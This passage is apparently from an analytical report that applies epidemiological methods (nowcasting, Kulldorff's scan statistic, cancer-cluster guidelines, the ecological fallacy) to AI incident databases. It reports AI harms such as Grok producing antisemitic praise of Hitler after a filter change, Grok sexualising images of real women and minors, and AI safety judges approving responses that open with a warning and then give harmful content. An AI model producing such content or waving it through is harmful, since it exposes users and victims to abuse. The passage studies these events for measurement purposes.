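The estimates can't show whether Americans face more of this harm than people elsewhere. OpenAI's 0.15% describes its users in general, so applying it to each country gives every country the same rate, and the totals differ only with the number of users. The incident databases can't show this either. Almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms attributed to AIID's twelve matching records for 2025 come from two records, one about OpenAI's statement on its users and the other about chatbot characters that appeared to be designed to promote harm. If a company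 publishes how many of its users are in distress, its chatbot and the country listed in the record can therefore look far more dangerous than those of a rival that publishes nothing.

### What automated detection may miss

People can't read millions of private conversations, so companies rely on software to find the harmful ones. OpenAI warns that when something is this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. In an invented example, 0.15% of users are in distress in each of two languages, and a detector finds 90% of them in both. It also wrongly flags one in 1,000 users who aren't in distress in the first language and two in 1,000 in the second. The second language would appear to have 1.4 times as much distress as the first, and more than half of the users flagged there would be false alarms.

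Detectors do seem to vary by language. In the ten-language test, Vij and colleagues had both people and another AI model judge the responses. The model's verdict differed from the human one for 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French, but for no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The largest of these differences exceed the gaps in safety that the test was meant to measure. The most common disagreement was over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the AI judge accepted. A company that relied on such a judge would undercount harm most in languages where its models tend to respond that way.

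Some harm also builds up over many conversations. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes the case of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of contact with a Character.AI companion. In such a relationship, there may be no single message that looks dangerous enough to trigger a safeguard. If harm were measured per conversation, each chat would count as a separate and mostly harmless event.

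Reviewers fluent in each language could check for these errors by reading a random sample of conversations, including ones the software had not flagged. Because serious cases are rare, they would also need to read extra conversations from higher-risk groups and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. For companion apps, they should sample consenting users instead of individual conversations, so that they can follow each person's conversations over several months.

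## Do AI side effects bunch in particular periods?

People can use the same chatbot for the same purposes, in the same language, and still suffer more harm in one month than in the next. Most incident records have dates, so an analyst can look for periods with more harm. The most obvious pattern is a steep rise in recorded incidents. Stanford HAI reports 233 incidents in AIID for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. In the OECD's monitor, AIM, incidents averaged 326 a month over the six months to January 2026, when they peaked at 435.

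The rise has probably continued. The OECD counted about 17,048 incidents and hazards in AIM in mid-September and about 19,672 in early December, an increase of roughly 32 a day. If 63% of the additions were incidents, as in Mengesha and colleagues' totals, AIM added about 620 incidents a month. Some of the additions may be older events, though, because the OECD is still recoding its records from before November 2024.

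The rise could reflect any or all of three things: more use, more harm per use and more reporting. Daniel Atherton, an editor at AIID, attributes part of it to closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

Misuse also accounts for much of the growth. The share of AIID incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its *AI Incident Tracker* attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. The share it attributes to a system's lack of capability or robustness, which is closer to a side effect, has fallen every year since 2021. The number of such incidents may still have risen. If their share had dropped from 60% of 100 incidents to 40% of 362 (the percentages are invented), their number would have risen from 60 to about 145.

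### Harm as a share of AI news

The OECD also compares its count with the amount of AI news. In a January 2026 talk, the OECD (2026) described incidents as a stable share of all the AI-related events it detects. By November, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described that share as falling. Harm stories have therefore not grown faster than other AI stories, which is what we would expect if general press interest in AI caused much of the rise.

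The harmful share can't show whether AI has become safer, because it measures harmful events against all AI events in the news, not against how much AI is used. More stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share even if the number of harms stayed the same. If the press covered 10,000 AI events in one year, 300 of them harmful, and 20,000 the next year, 500 of them harmful, the share would fall from 3% to 2.5%. Assuming reporters caught the same fraction of harms in both years, harm per use would have risen by a third if AI use grew by a quarter, but fallen by more than half if use quadrupled.

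Classification errors make the measure even less sensitive to real changes. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of true cases and wrongly accepts 2% of everything else. If true cases fell from 1% of AI news to 0.5%, the recorded share would fall only from 2.9% to 2.5%, so a halving would look like a drop of about a sixth.

The mix of subjects can also change while the total stays steady. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports into 14 themes. Some account for a growing share of the coverage, others for a shrinking share, and others come and go. An intermittent theme might reflect real clusters of incidents, or it might be a subject that editors return to whenever there is a trial or a new law.

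### Checking the news against California's crash reports

Companies that test driverless cars in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, whether or not a journalist notices it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with AIID month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025, to test whether AIID shows when driverless cars crash more. AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV received as many as 22 collision reports.

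The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means no linear relation. Because news takes time to appear, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation, with AIID two months behind, was 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relation between the series accounts for 1.5% of the variation in either one without the shift and 4% with it.

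Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, which they adapted from the way health agencies describe epidemics. In "Rapid Expansion", for example, incidents are increasing, while in "Endemic Mitigated" they continue at a moderate level. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck, so the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

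**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance alone would produce 9.7% agreement, so kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The sparseness of AIID explains much of this result. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months that the paper counts (its dates actually span 74). This put those months in a phase that the DMV's series never entered, so the two records could not have agreed in any of them. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. That agreement is still poor, though a little better than the kappa indicates.

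The two records also differ in scope, so the series would not have matched even if journalists had covered every collision in California. AIID's series includes incidents outside the state, incidents involving Teslas under human supervision, and one entry about allegations that Tesla misrepresented what its software could do.

Stronger evidence comes from Cruise's suspension of driverless operation in October 2023. In the DMV's data, Cruise's collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. In AIID, however, incidents were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, although that difference could easily be chance. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a burst of news coverage. An analyst using only AIID might have concluded that the danger was growing when the cars had just been taken off the road.

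Dividing incidents by miles driven doesn't show a clear trend either. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, and AIID has 39 incidents for those months, or 1.67 per million miles. The fitted rate fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years. That would be a large improvement, but if the true rate had stayed constant, chance would still produce a trend at least this steep about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The researchers suggest that more driving, rather than more danger per mile, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but these data can't establish it, particularly since some of the incidents happened outside California and the mileage covers only California.

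Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical methods applied to AIID aren't enough, and that panels of experts should interpret the counts. As a demonstration, they read the California reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's first in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023. Their reading found the exit, which the statistics had missed, but they already knew the industry's history and had analysed the DMV's data. A fairer test would give the reports to experts who had not seen the official figures. All three turning points also concern how much companies were driving, so they would not reveal a month when the cars became more dangerous.

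### Late reports and false declines

The most recent months in an incident database nearly always show too few events, because some have not been recorded yet. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 109 records that AIID's editors added from February to April 2026, with the date of each event. Only 45 of the events happened in those three months. Another 17 happened in January, 33 in 2025 and 14 in earlier years, as far back as 2017.

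Of the 45 recent events, 24 happened in February, 15 in March and 6 in April. The apparent decline may reflect delays in recording, because the editors had up to three months to find the February events and at most one month to find those from April. Epidemiologists correct for such delays by nowcasting, which means estimating how many events have happened but are not yet on record. They divide the number recorded so far by the share usually recorded after the same delay. The counts in this table are real, but the shares are invented.

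| Month of event | Recorded by the end of April | Share usually recorded by then | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 24 | 80% | 30 |
| March | 15 | 50% | 30 |
| April | 6 | 20% | 30 |

With these shares, the decline disappears, but the estimate for April is very uncertain. The 95% interval for a count of six runs from about 2 to 13, and multiplying by five widens it to between 11 and 65. Nowcasting also estimates only how many events will eventually be recorded, so it misses harms that never reach the database.

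Reporting delays differ greatly between kinds of harm. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues found that reports came an average of 170 days after the event. A few very late reports raise that average, since the curve they fitted to the delays implies that half the reports arrive within about 17 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% of incidents were reported within four months. A chart of all incidents will therefore overstate the share of deepfakes and understate the share of car crashes in the latest months, even if neither has become more or less common.

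The one-day figure probably measures how fast the news appears rather than how fast editors add it to AIID. Many of the deepfakes in Atherton's list were months or years old, including a December 2023 video in which the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić seems to endorse an investment scheme. Atherton had been searching the media of south-eastern Europe for cases that AIID had missed, and eight of the 14 records from before 2025 concern Croatia or Bulgaria. A search like this improves the database but changes the delays on which a nowcast depends. If past records took two months to arrive and an editor then adds a batch of two-year-old cases, the old shares no longer apply.

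The editors' workload also affects counts by date of entry. According to the roundups on either side of Atherton's list, AIID gained 108 records in the three months before it and 148 in the three months after it. This increase of more than a third could reflect more harm, more news coverage or more hours of searching. Analysts should chart incidents by the date of the event and mark the last few months as incomplete.

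### A break in the deepfake series

Abraham and colleagues also looked for a turning point in AIID's 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Their analysis shows how much the date of a turning point can depend on the method, but it can't show when side effects bunch because most of these incidents are misuse.

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used a proxy for exposure, the stars that eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like. They made each star count for half as much after 24 months, to allow for tools going out of date. Their model predicted the number of incidents in each month from these stars, worldwide Google searches for "deepfake" and a time trend. They then looked for lasting changes in the gap between the actual and predicted numbers.

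The researchers found a break in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. Incidents averaged above the prediction over the remaining 43 months. The upward shift still appears under most changes of method, but its date varies. When the researchers reran the analysis with different half-lives for the stars, the main break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. In a finer division of the same series, the only period well above the prediction begins in January 2023.

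Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. A tool can't have caused a rise that began before people could use it, so testing this explanation requires a reliable date for the break. The candidate dates span 16 months, too wide a range to attribute the rise to any particular release.

The finer division raises another problem.

| Period | Deepfake incidents a month | Gap from the prediction, in standard deviations |
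|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 to September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February to September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

The last period has by far the most incidents, yet its gap is close to zero, much as it was when there was one incident every five months. The researchers interpret this as a return to normal relative to the number of available tools, and leave open whether the risk fell or the number of stars just grew faster. But their prediction also includes a time trend that curves upwards, so if incidents grow along that curve, there is no gap, however common deepfakes become. The gap therefore doesn't measure incidents per tool. Stars are also a weak measure of exposure, because they reflect programmers' interest and leave out commercial apps that anyone can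 use.

Public attention is hard to separate from harm. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in Google searches is associated with 88% more incidents, though the p-value is 0.121. Attention could lead people to report more deepfakes, or a famous deepfake could lead people to search for the term. The database can also attract attention. Early in 2026, an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline presented this as the finding of a study. Readers of such a story may well submit more cases.

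Small numbers make it equally hard to date the effects of policies. Deepfake incidents fell significantly below the prediction in the three months after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020, compared with the three months before. But at 0.2 or 0.3 incidents a month, each period would typically contain about one incident.

### Outbreaks with a single source

Epidemiologists investigating an outbreak draw an epidemic curve, a bar chart of cases by when each person fell ill. Its shape is a clue to the cause. In a common-source outbreak, such as one caused by a contaminated dish at a wedding, cases rise sharply to one peak and then fall. If people keep consuming from the same source, such as a polluted well, cases continue until someone closes it. An infection that passes from person to person tends to produce successive, growing waves.

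An update to a popular AI product can be a common source of side effects, like the wedding dish, because millions of people may receive it within days. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic language and praise for Adolf Hitler on the social network X. Stanford HAI's account fits a common source, since the trouble emerged shortly after a system update that relaxed the safety filters. Screenshots spread across X within hours. xAI then removed the content and cut off the source by temporarily suspending Grok's text replies. Users had prompted the chatbot, in some cases perhaps to provoke it, so not every reply was a side effect.

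Grok's image tool caused a larger outbreak the following winter. Booth reports that an update in late December 2025 let many people use the tool to sexualise pictures of real women and minors. By one estimate, it was producing 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. By 19 January, xAI had restricted the image tools to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

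These images were misuse, but the update made them possible on that scale. The curve could therefore have combined two shapes, with a sudden start when the tool changed and further growth as users copied one another's requests. Booth gives no figure for the period after the restrictions, so it isn't clear how much they curbed the outbreak. To draw the curve, an investigator would need hourly counts from xAI, starting before the update.

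Incident databases are much too coarse to show how harms bunch in time. At 6,700 images an hour, Grok would have produced about 161,000 in a day. Of the records AIID added from February to April, only one covers users who had Grok sexualise images of Renée Good, a woman killed in Minneapolis that January. In a monthly chart, that record counts the same as one about a stranded delivery van. AIM may instead overcount. Late articles tend to become separate records, so a scandal that brings bans and investigations in several countries could produce many of them. AIM's peak of 435 incidents came in January 2026, and an analyst could test how much of it was due to Grok by removing every record that names the chatbot.

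Smaller outbreaks can follow the same pattern. In February 2026, Olive, the supermarket chain Woolworths' customer-service assistant, reportedly began telling callers anecdotes about an "angry mother" after an upgrade to Google's Gemini model. On 31 March, some of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in traffic during a reported system failure, stranding passengers. The robotaxi failure was not tied to an update, but a shared system can stop many cars at once. Treating each stopped car as an independent event would therefore greatly overstate the evidence that Wuhan's streets were the problem.

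### A changed system or a changed world?

A sudden rise in harm can also come from a change outside the product, such as the arrival of Covid-19 in hospitals that used Epic's sepsis alarm, or the surge in voting questions to Claude on Election Day. The timing and spread of a rise can help distinguish these explanations.

| What changed | When the rise begins | Where it appears | What should end it |
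|---|---|---|---|
| The system | When the new version reaches users | In one product, wherever people use that version | Withdrawing the version |
| The world | When the outside event begins | Where the event is happening, often in several products | The end of the event, or adapting the system to it |
| The reporting | When a news story, a legal duty or an editor's search begins | In incident records but not in the product's own logs | Fading interest, or the end of the search |

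Timing alone can mislead, because companies release updates so often that almost any rise in side effects will follow one. A staged release, in which a company sends an update to some users first, gives better evidence because the other users serve as a comparison group during the same week. This invented example gives harmful answers per 100,000 conversations.

| | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
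| Users who received the update | 5 | 20 |
| Users who did not | 5 | 8 |

Harm rose by 3 among users without the update, so something else had also changed, perhaps a news event that prompted riskier questions. Harm rose by 15 among users with the update, so the update was responsible for the other 12. This assumes that the company chose at random which users got the update first. If it started with its heaviest users, or with a single country, the two groups might have reacted differently to the same news.

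Outsiders can rarely compare incidents across versions of an AI system, since incident records seldom identify the version. Companies could help by publishing the date, time and countries of each release. Researchers could then check whether reports of a new kind of harm began in the countries that received the update first.

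## When is a cluster real, and does it hold for individual systems?

A cluster is a larger number of cases in one place, setting or period than expected from the level of exposure. Suppose reports about a chatbot increase in one country after an update, although people there used it no more than usual. The excess may be due to the update, to chance, or to one event being entered in the database many times. Even if more harm really did occur there, the chatbot may not have caused it.

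### Small places have the most extreme rates

Gelman and Price (1999) observe that almost all the US counties with the highest recorded cancer rates have small populations. The central and western states have many low-population counties, so a map of the highest rates highlights a larger share of their counties.

An invented example shows why. An AI tool causes one harm per 100,000 uses everywhere, so no region is more dangerous than another.

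| | 100 small regions | 10 large regions |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in each region | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Harms expected in each region | 1 | 100 |
| Regions with no harms | About 37 | 0 |
| Regions with at least three times the true rate | About 8 | 0 |

A ranking of these regions would have small ones at both the top and the bottom and large ones in the middle. Similarly, both the best-performing and the worst-performing schools were small. Gelman (2016) cites the statistician Howard Wainer's view that the Gates Foundation overlooked this when it spent millions of dollars on small schools.

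Analysts can reduce the problem by pulling each small region's rate towards the overall rate, as Jang did with Austin's robotaxi crashes. But a small region that really is dangerous will then look ordinary until many harms have occurred there. Gelman concludes that "all maps of parameter estimates are misleading".

### Drawing the boundary after seeing the cases

People usually notice a few cases and then decide which area they belong to. *Cancer Clusters*, an archived fact sheet from the US National Cancer Institute, warns that investigators tend to widen the area as they find more cases, which creates many clusters that aren't real.

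The Californian farming town of McFarland became famous in the 1980s after a mother whose child had cancer learned of four other children with cancer within a few blocks. *Cancer Cluster Myth* (Gawande, 1999) reports that doctors soon found six more cases in the town of 6,400 people, bringing the total to 11, and that the childhood cancer rate was four times the expected one. The expected number of cases was therefore about 2.75, and a town like this would have 11 or more by chance about once in 7,000 times. But the United States then had about 240 million people, enough for 37,500 groups of that size, so around five of those groups would have had that many cases by chance. The excess in McFarland could have had a cause, but its size alone can't establish that.

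The same thing happens with dates. Suppose a company logs 100 harmful events in a year of steady use, an average of ten every 36.5 days. An analyst finds 20 in one 36.5-day period. How surprising that is depends on how the analyst chose the period.

| How the analyst chose the period | Probability of 20 or more events by chance |
|---|---|
| Named the dates in advance | 0.2% |
| Divided the year into ten periods and picked the worst | 2% |
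| Moved the start date to wherever the count was highest | About 12% |

Testing many kinds of harm also produces false clusters. Foster, Lavery and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns*, remind US health departments that 5% of tests at the usual threshold will be significant by chance, so an analyst who tests ten kinds of harm in each of 50 countries should expect about 25 false clusters.

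### The scan statistic

The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff designed a test that allows for this kind of searching. It starts from the assumption that cases occur everywhere in proportion to a known quantity, such as population, according to Northern Kentucky University's *Kulldorff's Spatial Scan Statistic*. For AI side effects, the best quantity would be exposure. The test works like this:

1. Work out how many cases each place should have, given its share of all exposure.
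2. Centre a circular window on one place and widen it step by step to take in its neighbours. Do the same for every other place.
3. For each window with more cases than expected, calculate the likelihood ratio below.
4. Keep the window with the highest ratio.
5. Scatter the same total number of cases at random, in proportion to exposure, and repeat the whole search. Do this 999 times.
6. See how many of the 999 simulated maps have a highest ratio at least as large as the real one.

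With *c* cases inside the window, *E* expected there and *C* on the whole map, the ratio is:

**likelihood ratio = (c ÷ E)^c × ((C − c) ÷ (C − E))^(C − c)**

The likelihood ratio measures how much better the data fit if the window has its own harm rate than if one rate applies everywhere. If the window contains 20 of 100 cases and 10 were expected, the ratio is 2^20 × (80 ÷ 90)^80, or about 85. Analysts usually report its natural logarithm, here 4.4.

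Whether 4.4 is large depends on how often the simulated random maps reach it. If 240 (an invented figure) of the 999 random maps had a maximum of 4.4 or more, the p-value would be 241 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.24. A search of a map with no real cluster would then produce a maximum this high about a quarter of the time. The p-value already accounts for the search, because the computer searches each random map the same way as the real one.

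Foster and colleagues advise against windows that cover more than half of the data or the study area, and warn that a badly chosen size limit produces clusters that are too large or too small. Real clusters can have irregular shapes, so Tango and Takahashi developed a version of Kulldorff's test with flexible windows. Kulldorff's test can also search time and space together, which would suit a problem such as a faulty update that reached a few countries for a few weeks.

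If investigators already suspect a source, they can use a focused test, which looks for an excess around that source instead of searching the whole map. For AI, this might mean testing only the hospitals that received a certain update. Foster and colleagues stress that investigators must identify the source beforehand. If they pick the update because harms followed it, they have in effect searched for a cluster, even if they report a focused test.

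A significant result shows only that the cases don't follow the expected numbers. AIAAIC lists 424 American incidents out of 905, whereas the US share of world population would predict about 38. The log-likelihood ratio is over 700, far higher than simulations based on the expected numbers would produce, but the excess could come from American newspaper coverage and heavier AI use as well as from more harm. To find clusters of harm rather than of reporting, an analyst would have to include both exposure and reporting probability in the expected numbers.

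### When one source produces many records

The scan statistic also assumes that cases are independent, but incident records often aren't. One lawsuit over a hiring tool might lead to a separate record for each plaintiff, and one faulty product can harm people in dozens of places. Two products accounted for 63% of the medical device reports that Babic and colleagues examined.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists "platform-level non-independence" among the threats to its findings on children. It reports only counts and runs no statistical tests, so it doesn't overstate significance, but anyone who tests its data for clusters would have to account for this non-independence.

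Here is the earlier example again, with the same 10% of exposure inside the window.

| What the 100 records represent | Cases inside | Expected inside | Total cases | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate events | 20 | 10 | 100 | 4.4 |
| 11 of the 20 records inside come from one lawsuit, which now counts once | 10 | 9 | 90 | 0.06 |
| The database recorded every event twice, and each now counts once | 10 | 5 | 50 | 2.2 |

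Merging the lawsuit's records removes the cluster. Double recording is harder to spot, because the window holds twice the expected number of cases whether or not the analyst removes the duplicates. But the duplicates make the evidence look much stronger. If a window is named in advance and expected to hold a tenth of the cases, chance would put 20 or more of 100 independent cases in it about one time in 500, but 10 or more of 50 about one time in 40.

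Analysts can also keep all the records and change the simulations to place the lawsuit's 11 records together in each random map. All 11 would then fall inside the window in 10% of the maps, and the chance of 20 or more records in a window chosen in advance would rise from 0.2% to about 5%.

Merging records can hide how many people were harmed, though. If one product injured 11 patients, merging their records would count 11 harms as one. An analyst can run the test twice, counting people harmed and then separate sources, and repeat it with each large source left out in turn. If the cluster disappears without one product, that product is the first place to look for a cause.

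### How health agencies investigate clusters

US state health departments hear about more than 1,000 suspected cancer clusters a year, according to an American Cancer Society figure cited in guidelines by Foster and colleagues. The guidelines divide the response into three phases.

First, an official records what the caller knows about the types of cancer, the patients' ages, the area, the dates and any suspected pollution. Many inquiries end there. For the rest, the department works through ten criteria on the cancer pattern and the local environment. It also calculates the standardised incidence ratio, the number of observed cases divided by the number expected for a population with the same mix of ages. If there are 20 cases where 10 were expected, the ratio is 2, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.0. Foster and colleagues say that the decision shouldn't rest on statistical significance,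 since small numbers can affect it. In the last phase, the department checks whether a full study is feasible and writes a formal case definition and a hypothesis before starting one.

Under the guidelines, the cases in a cluster must be of the same cancer, or of cancers with related causes. A group of AI incidents that combined deepfakes, car crashes and rejected job applicants wouldn't meet a comparable standard.

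Even careful investigations rarely find a cause. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 government investigations, nearly all from 1990 to 2011, covering 567 cancers or groups of cancers.

| Result | Number | Share of the 567 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed increase | 72 | 13% |
| Some evidence of a link to a suspected exposure | 3 | 0.5% |
| Clear cause | 1 | 0.2% |

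Vague concerns were part of the problem. In 281 of the 567, people were worried about all cancers together, and half of the 48 reports on brain cancer named no suspected cause. The two weaker links involved childhood cancers in Massachusetts and New Jersey. In New Jersey, investigators found the association in girls but not boys. This is a reason for caution, because chance can easily produce a result in one of several subgroups.

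The cluster with a clear cause was in the area around Charleston, South Carolina, where cancer of the lining of the lung occurred at four times the expected rate. Of the 19 patients, 12 had worked at the same naval shipyard, and doctors already knew that shipyard workers exposed to asbestos had a higher risk of this disease. The shared source explained the cluster, although it would be a problem in a test that assumes cases are independent.

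Some AI clusters should be easier to explain than cancer clusters. Asbestos-related cancer can take 30 years or more to appear, and people move house in the meantime. In a Californian study of 380 children with leukaemia, about 65% had moved between birth and diagnosis. An AI tool's wrong answer often causes harm within days, and the company may still have a log of it, though investigators would need access to that log. Slow harms, such as dependence on a companion chatbot, would present some of the same difficulties as cancer.

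### The ecological fallacy

Even if the cluster passes all these checks and one country really does have more harm, that doesn't show that the AI system most common there is the dangerous one. Drawing that conclusion would be an ecological fallacy, because it infers something about individual cases from data about groups.

Robinson's classic 1950 demonstration, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to compare illiteracy with birthplace and race among individuals aged ten or over, then among states, and then among the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions.

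| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | +0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Black | +0.203 | +0.773 | +0.946 |

About 9.9% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants had settled mainly in states where the native-born population was unusually literate. For race, the state figures show the correct direction of the relation among individuals but greatly exaggerate its strength.

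Robinson showed that the correlation among groups depends on three things: the correlation among individuals in the whole population (*r*), the average correlation within areas (*w*), and how much each characteristic varies between areas (*a* and *b*, each from 0 to 1). His equation, slightly rearranged, is:

**group correlation = (r − w × √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)) ÷ (a × b)**

When areas differ only moderately, *a* × *b* is small, and dividing by it turns a tiny difference into a large correlation. For example, if *r* is 0.118, as for birthplace, and we use made-up values of *w* = 0.14, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.15, the group correlation is −0.59. The correlation between areas is then strongly negative, even though it is positive among individuals and within areas.

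The same thing could happen with AI. In this invented example, two countries have equal numbers of patients, and every hospital is the same size.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using an AI tool | 80% | 20% |
| Harms per 1,000 patients with the tool | 8 | 3 |
| Harms per 1,000 patients without it | 10 | 4 |
| Harms per 1,000 patients overall | 8.4 | 3.8 |

Within each country, hospitals that use the tool have less harm than hospitals that don't. The national totals still make the tool look dangerous, because Country X uses it more and has over twice as much harm as the other country. Country X may have sicker patients or count harm more thoroughly.

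The totals alone can't show how often patients treated with the tool were harmed. In Country X, a total of 8.4 harms per 1,000 patients is compatible with any rate from zero to 10.5 per 1,000 among patients treated with the tool. Even the lower rates among these patients within each country don't prove that the tool prevents harm, since better-staffed hospitals might be more likely to buy it.

A record for each patient doesn't solve the problem if the analyst ignores which country the patient is in. When we pool the two countries, patients treated with the tool have 7.0 harms per 1,000 and the others have 5.2. The tool looks harmful again because most of the patients treated with it are in the country with more harm of every kind.

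### Merging and splitting the groups

Results can also change when an analyst redraws the groups, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. When Robinson merged 48 states into nine divisions, the correlation between race and illiteracy rose from 0.773 to 0.946, though the people and their literacy were the same. Merging areas averages out many individual differences, so the correlation between the averages usually looks stronger.

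The choice of boundaries can also create or remove a cluster. For example, four districts in a row might each have a million uses of an AI system, with 2, 8, 8 and 2 harms (invented numbers). If an analyst merges the first two districts and the last two, each half has 10 harms and there is no cluster. If the analyst merges only the middle two, the merged area has four times the harm rate of the districts on either side.

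A ranking of sectors also depends partly on how finely each one is divided. A database might put hospital alarms and child-protection software together under "health and social work", or list them separately, which would give each a lower count than the combined sector. Choosing between months and quarters can change the apparent clusters in time too.

A common remedy is to repeat the analysis with several sets of boundaries and see whether the result holds. It also helps to choose boundaries that match the suspected cause. Foster and colleagues give the example of a water distribution system, which may cross county borders. For an AI side effect, the equivalent might be all the hospitals, in any country, that use the same model version and alarm threshold.

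### When group data are the right data

Robinson's paper persuaded many researchers to trust only individual data. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) accept his calculations but not that conclusion. They reanalysed the same census, adding whether each state's laws segregated schools by race. Illiteracy was higher among both white and black people in states with these laws, and the effect was stronger among black people. Differences in the mix of residents couldn't account for the large differences between states.

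No study of individuals within a single state could have detected the effect of a law that applied to everyone there. Looking only at individuals is a mistake the researchers call the individualistic fallacy.

Some causes affect individuals differently depending on where they live. Harvard Medical School's account of the study gives an example from the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did better in regions with a higher percentage of black residents, although black people were less likely to vote for him. White people in those regions must have been more likely to vote for him than white people elsewhere. An analyst could have misjudged how black people voted by looking only at regions, or missed how the region affected white voters by looking only at individuals.

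AI harm has group-level causes too. A country might require a person to confirm every face-recognition match, or a hospital chain might set one alarm threshold for all its sites. To study such a rule, researchers have to compare groups that have it with groups that don't, or the same group before and after the rule changed. Researchers may also have only group data, because privacy law or company secrecy prevents them from linking each person's AI use to what happened afterwards.

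### Models with both levels

A multilevel model, like the one Subramanian and colleagues used, estimates individual and group effects together. For the hospital tool, a simple version would be:

**log odds of harm = baseline + b × tool + c × law + country effect**

The odds are the chance that a patient comes to harm divided by the chance that the patient doesn't. "Tool" is 1 if the AI tool was in use and 0 if it wasn't, and "law" is 1 if the country requires a person to check its output. The model estimates *b* by comparing patients with and without the tool, and *c* by comparing countries. The country effect covers other differences between countries, and the model pulls it towards zero for countries with little data, which limits the small-number problem.

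Researchers can extend the model by letting *b* vary by country, to see whether the tool does better in some places than others. They can also add each country's average use of the tool, which separates the comparison within countries from the comparison between them. This is called within- and between-group regression. In the example of Countries X and Y, the relation would be negative within countries and positive between them, which would be a sign that something other than the tool distinguishes the countries.

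To estimate *b* with these models, researchers need records of both harmed and unharmed patients, each marked with the hospital, the country and the use of the tool. To estimate *c*, they need many countries. With only two, one with the law and one without, they couldn't separate the law's effect from the effects of other differences between the countries, even with a million patients in each. The models also can't correct for unrecorded causes, such as how sick the patients were.

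Public incident databases can't supply these data because they don't record harmless uses. Hospital records can come much closer to supplying them, but even the nine-hospital test of Epic's sepsis alarm had too few hospitals to separate the effects of size, staffing and alarm rules.

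## Do differences between places show distribution shift?

One region can have a truly higher rate of AI harm than another without any distribution shift. Its clinics may run an older version of the product, for example, or have fewer people checking the output. To attribute the higher rate to distribution shift, an analyst has to show that conditions in the region differed from those the developers built and tested the system for, and that this difference made the system's results worse.

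### Types of shift

Suppose an AI tool helps clinics decide which callers need to see a doctor the same day. Its developers built and tested it on calls from Region A, and clinics in Region B now use it too. Let X be what the tool receives, such as the caller's age, symptoms and medical history, and let Y be whether the caller turns out to need urgent care. P(X) describes the mix of callers, and P(Y given X) is the chance that a caller with particular details needs urgent care.

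| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example in Region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | More callers are old and have several illnesses |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | In a flu outbreak, more callers need urgent care, but those who do describe the same symptoms as before |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | Sometimes P(X) | Malaria is common, so the same fever is more often an emergency |

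Label shift usually changes P(Y given X) too, since a cough is more likely to be serious when serious illness is common. It differs from other kinds of shift in what causes the change. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which a model's performance changes by exactly the same amount whether a shift in outcomes changed the inputs or a shift in inputs changed the outcomes. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to know whether the outcomes cause the inputs or the inputs cause the outcomes.

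### Other reasons for a gap

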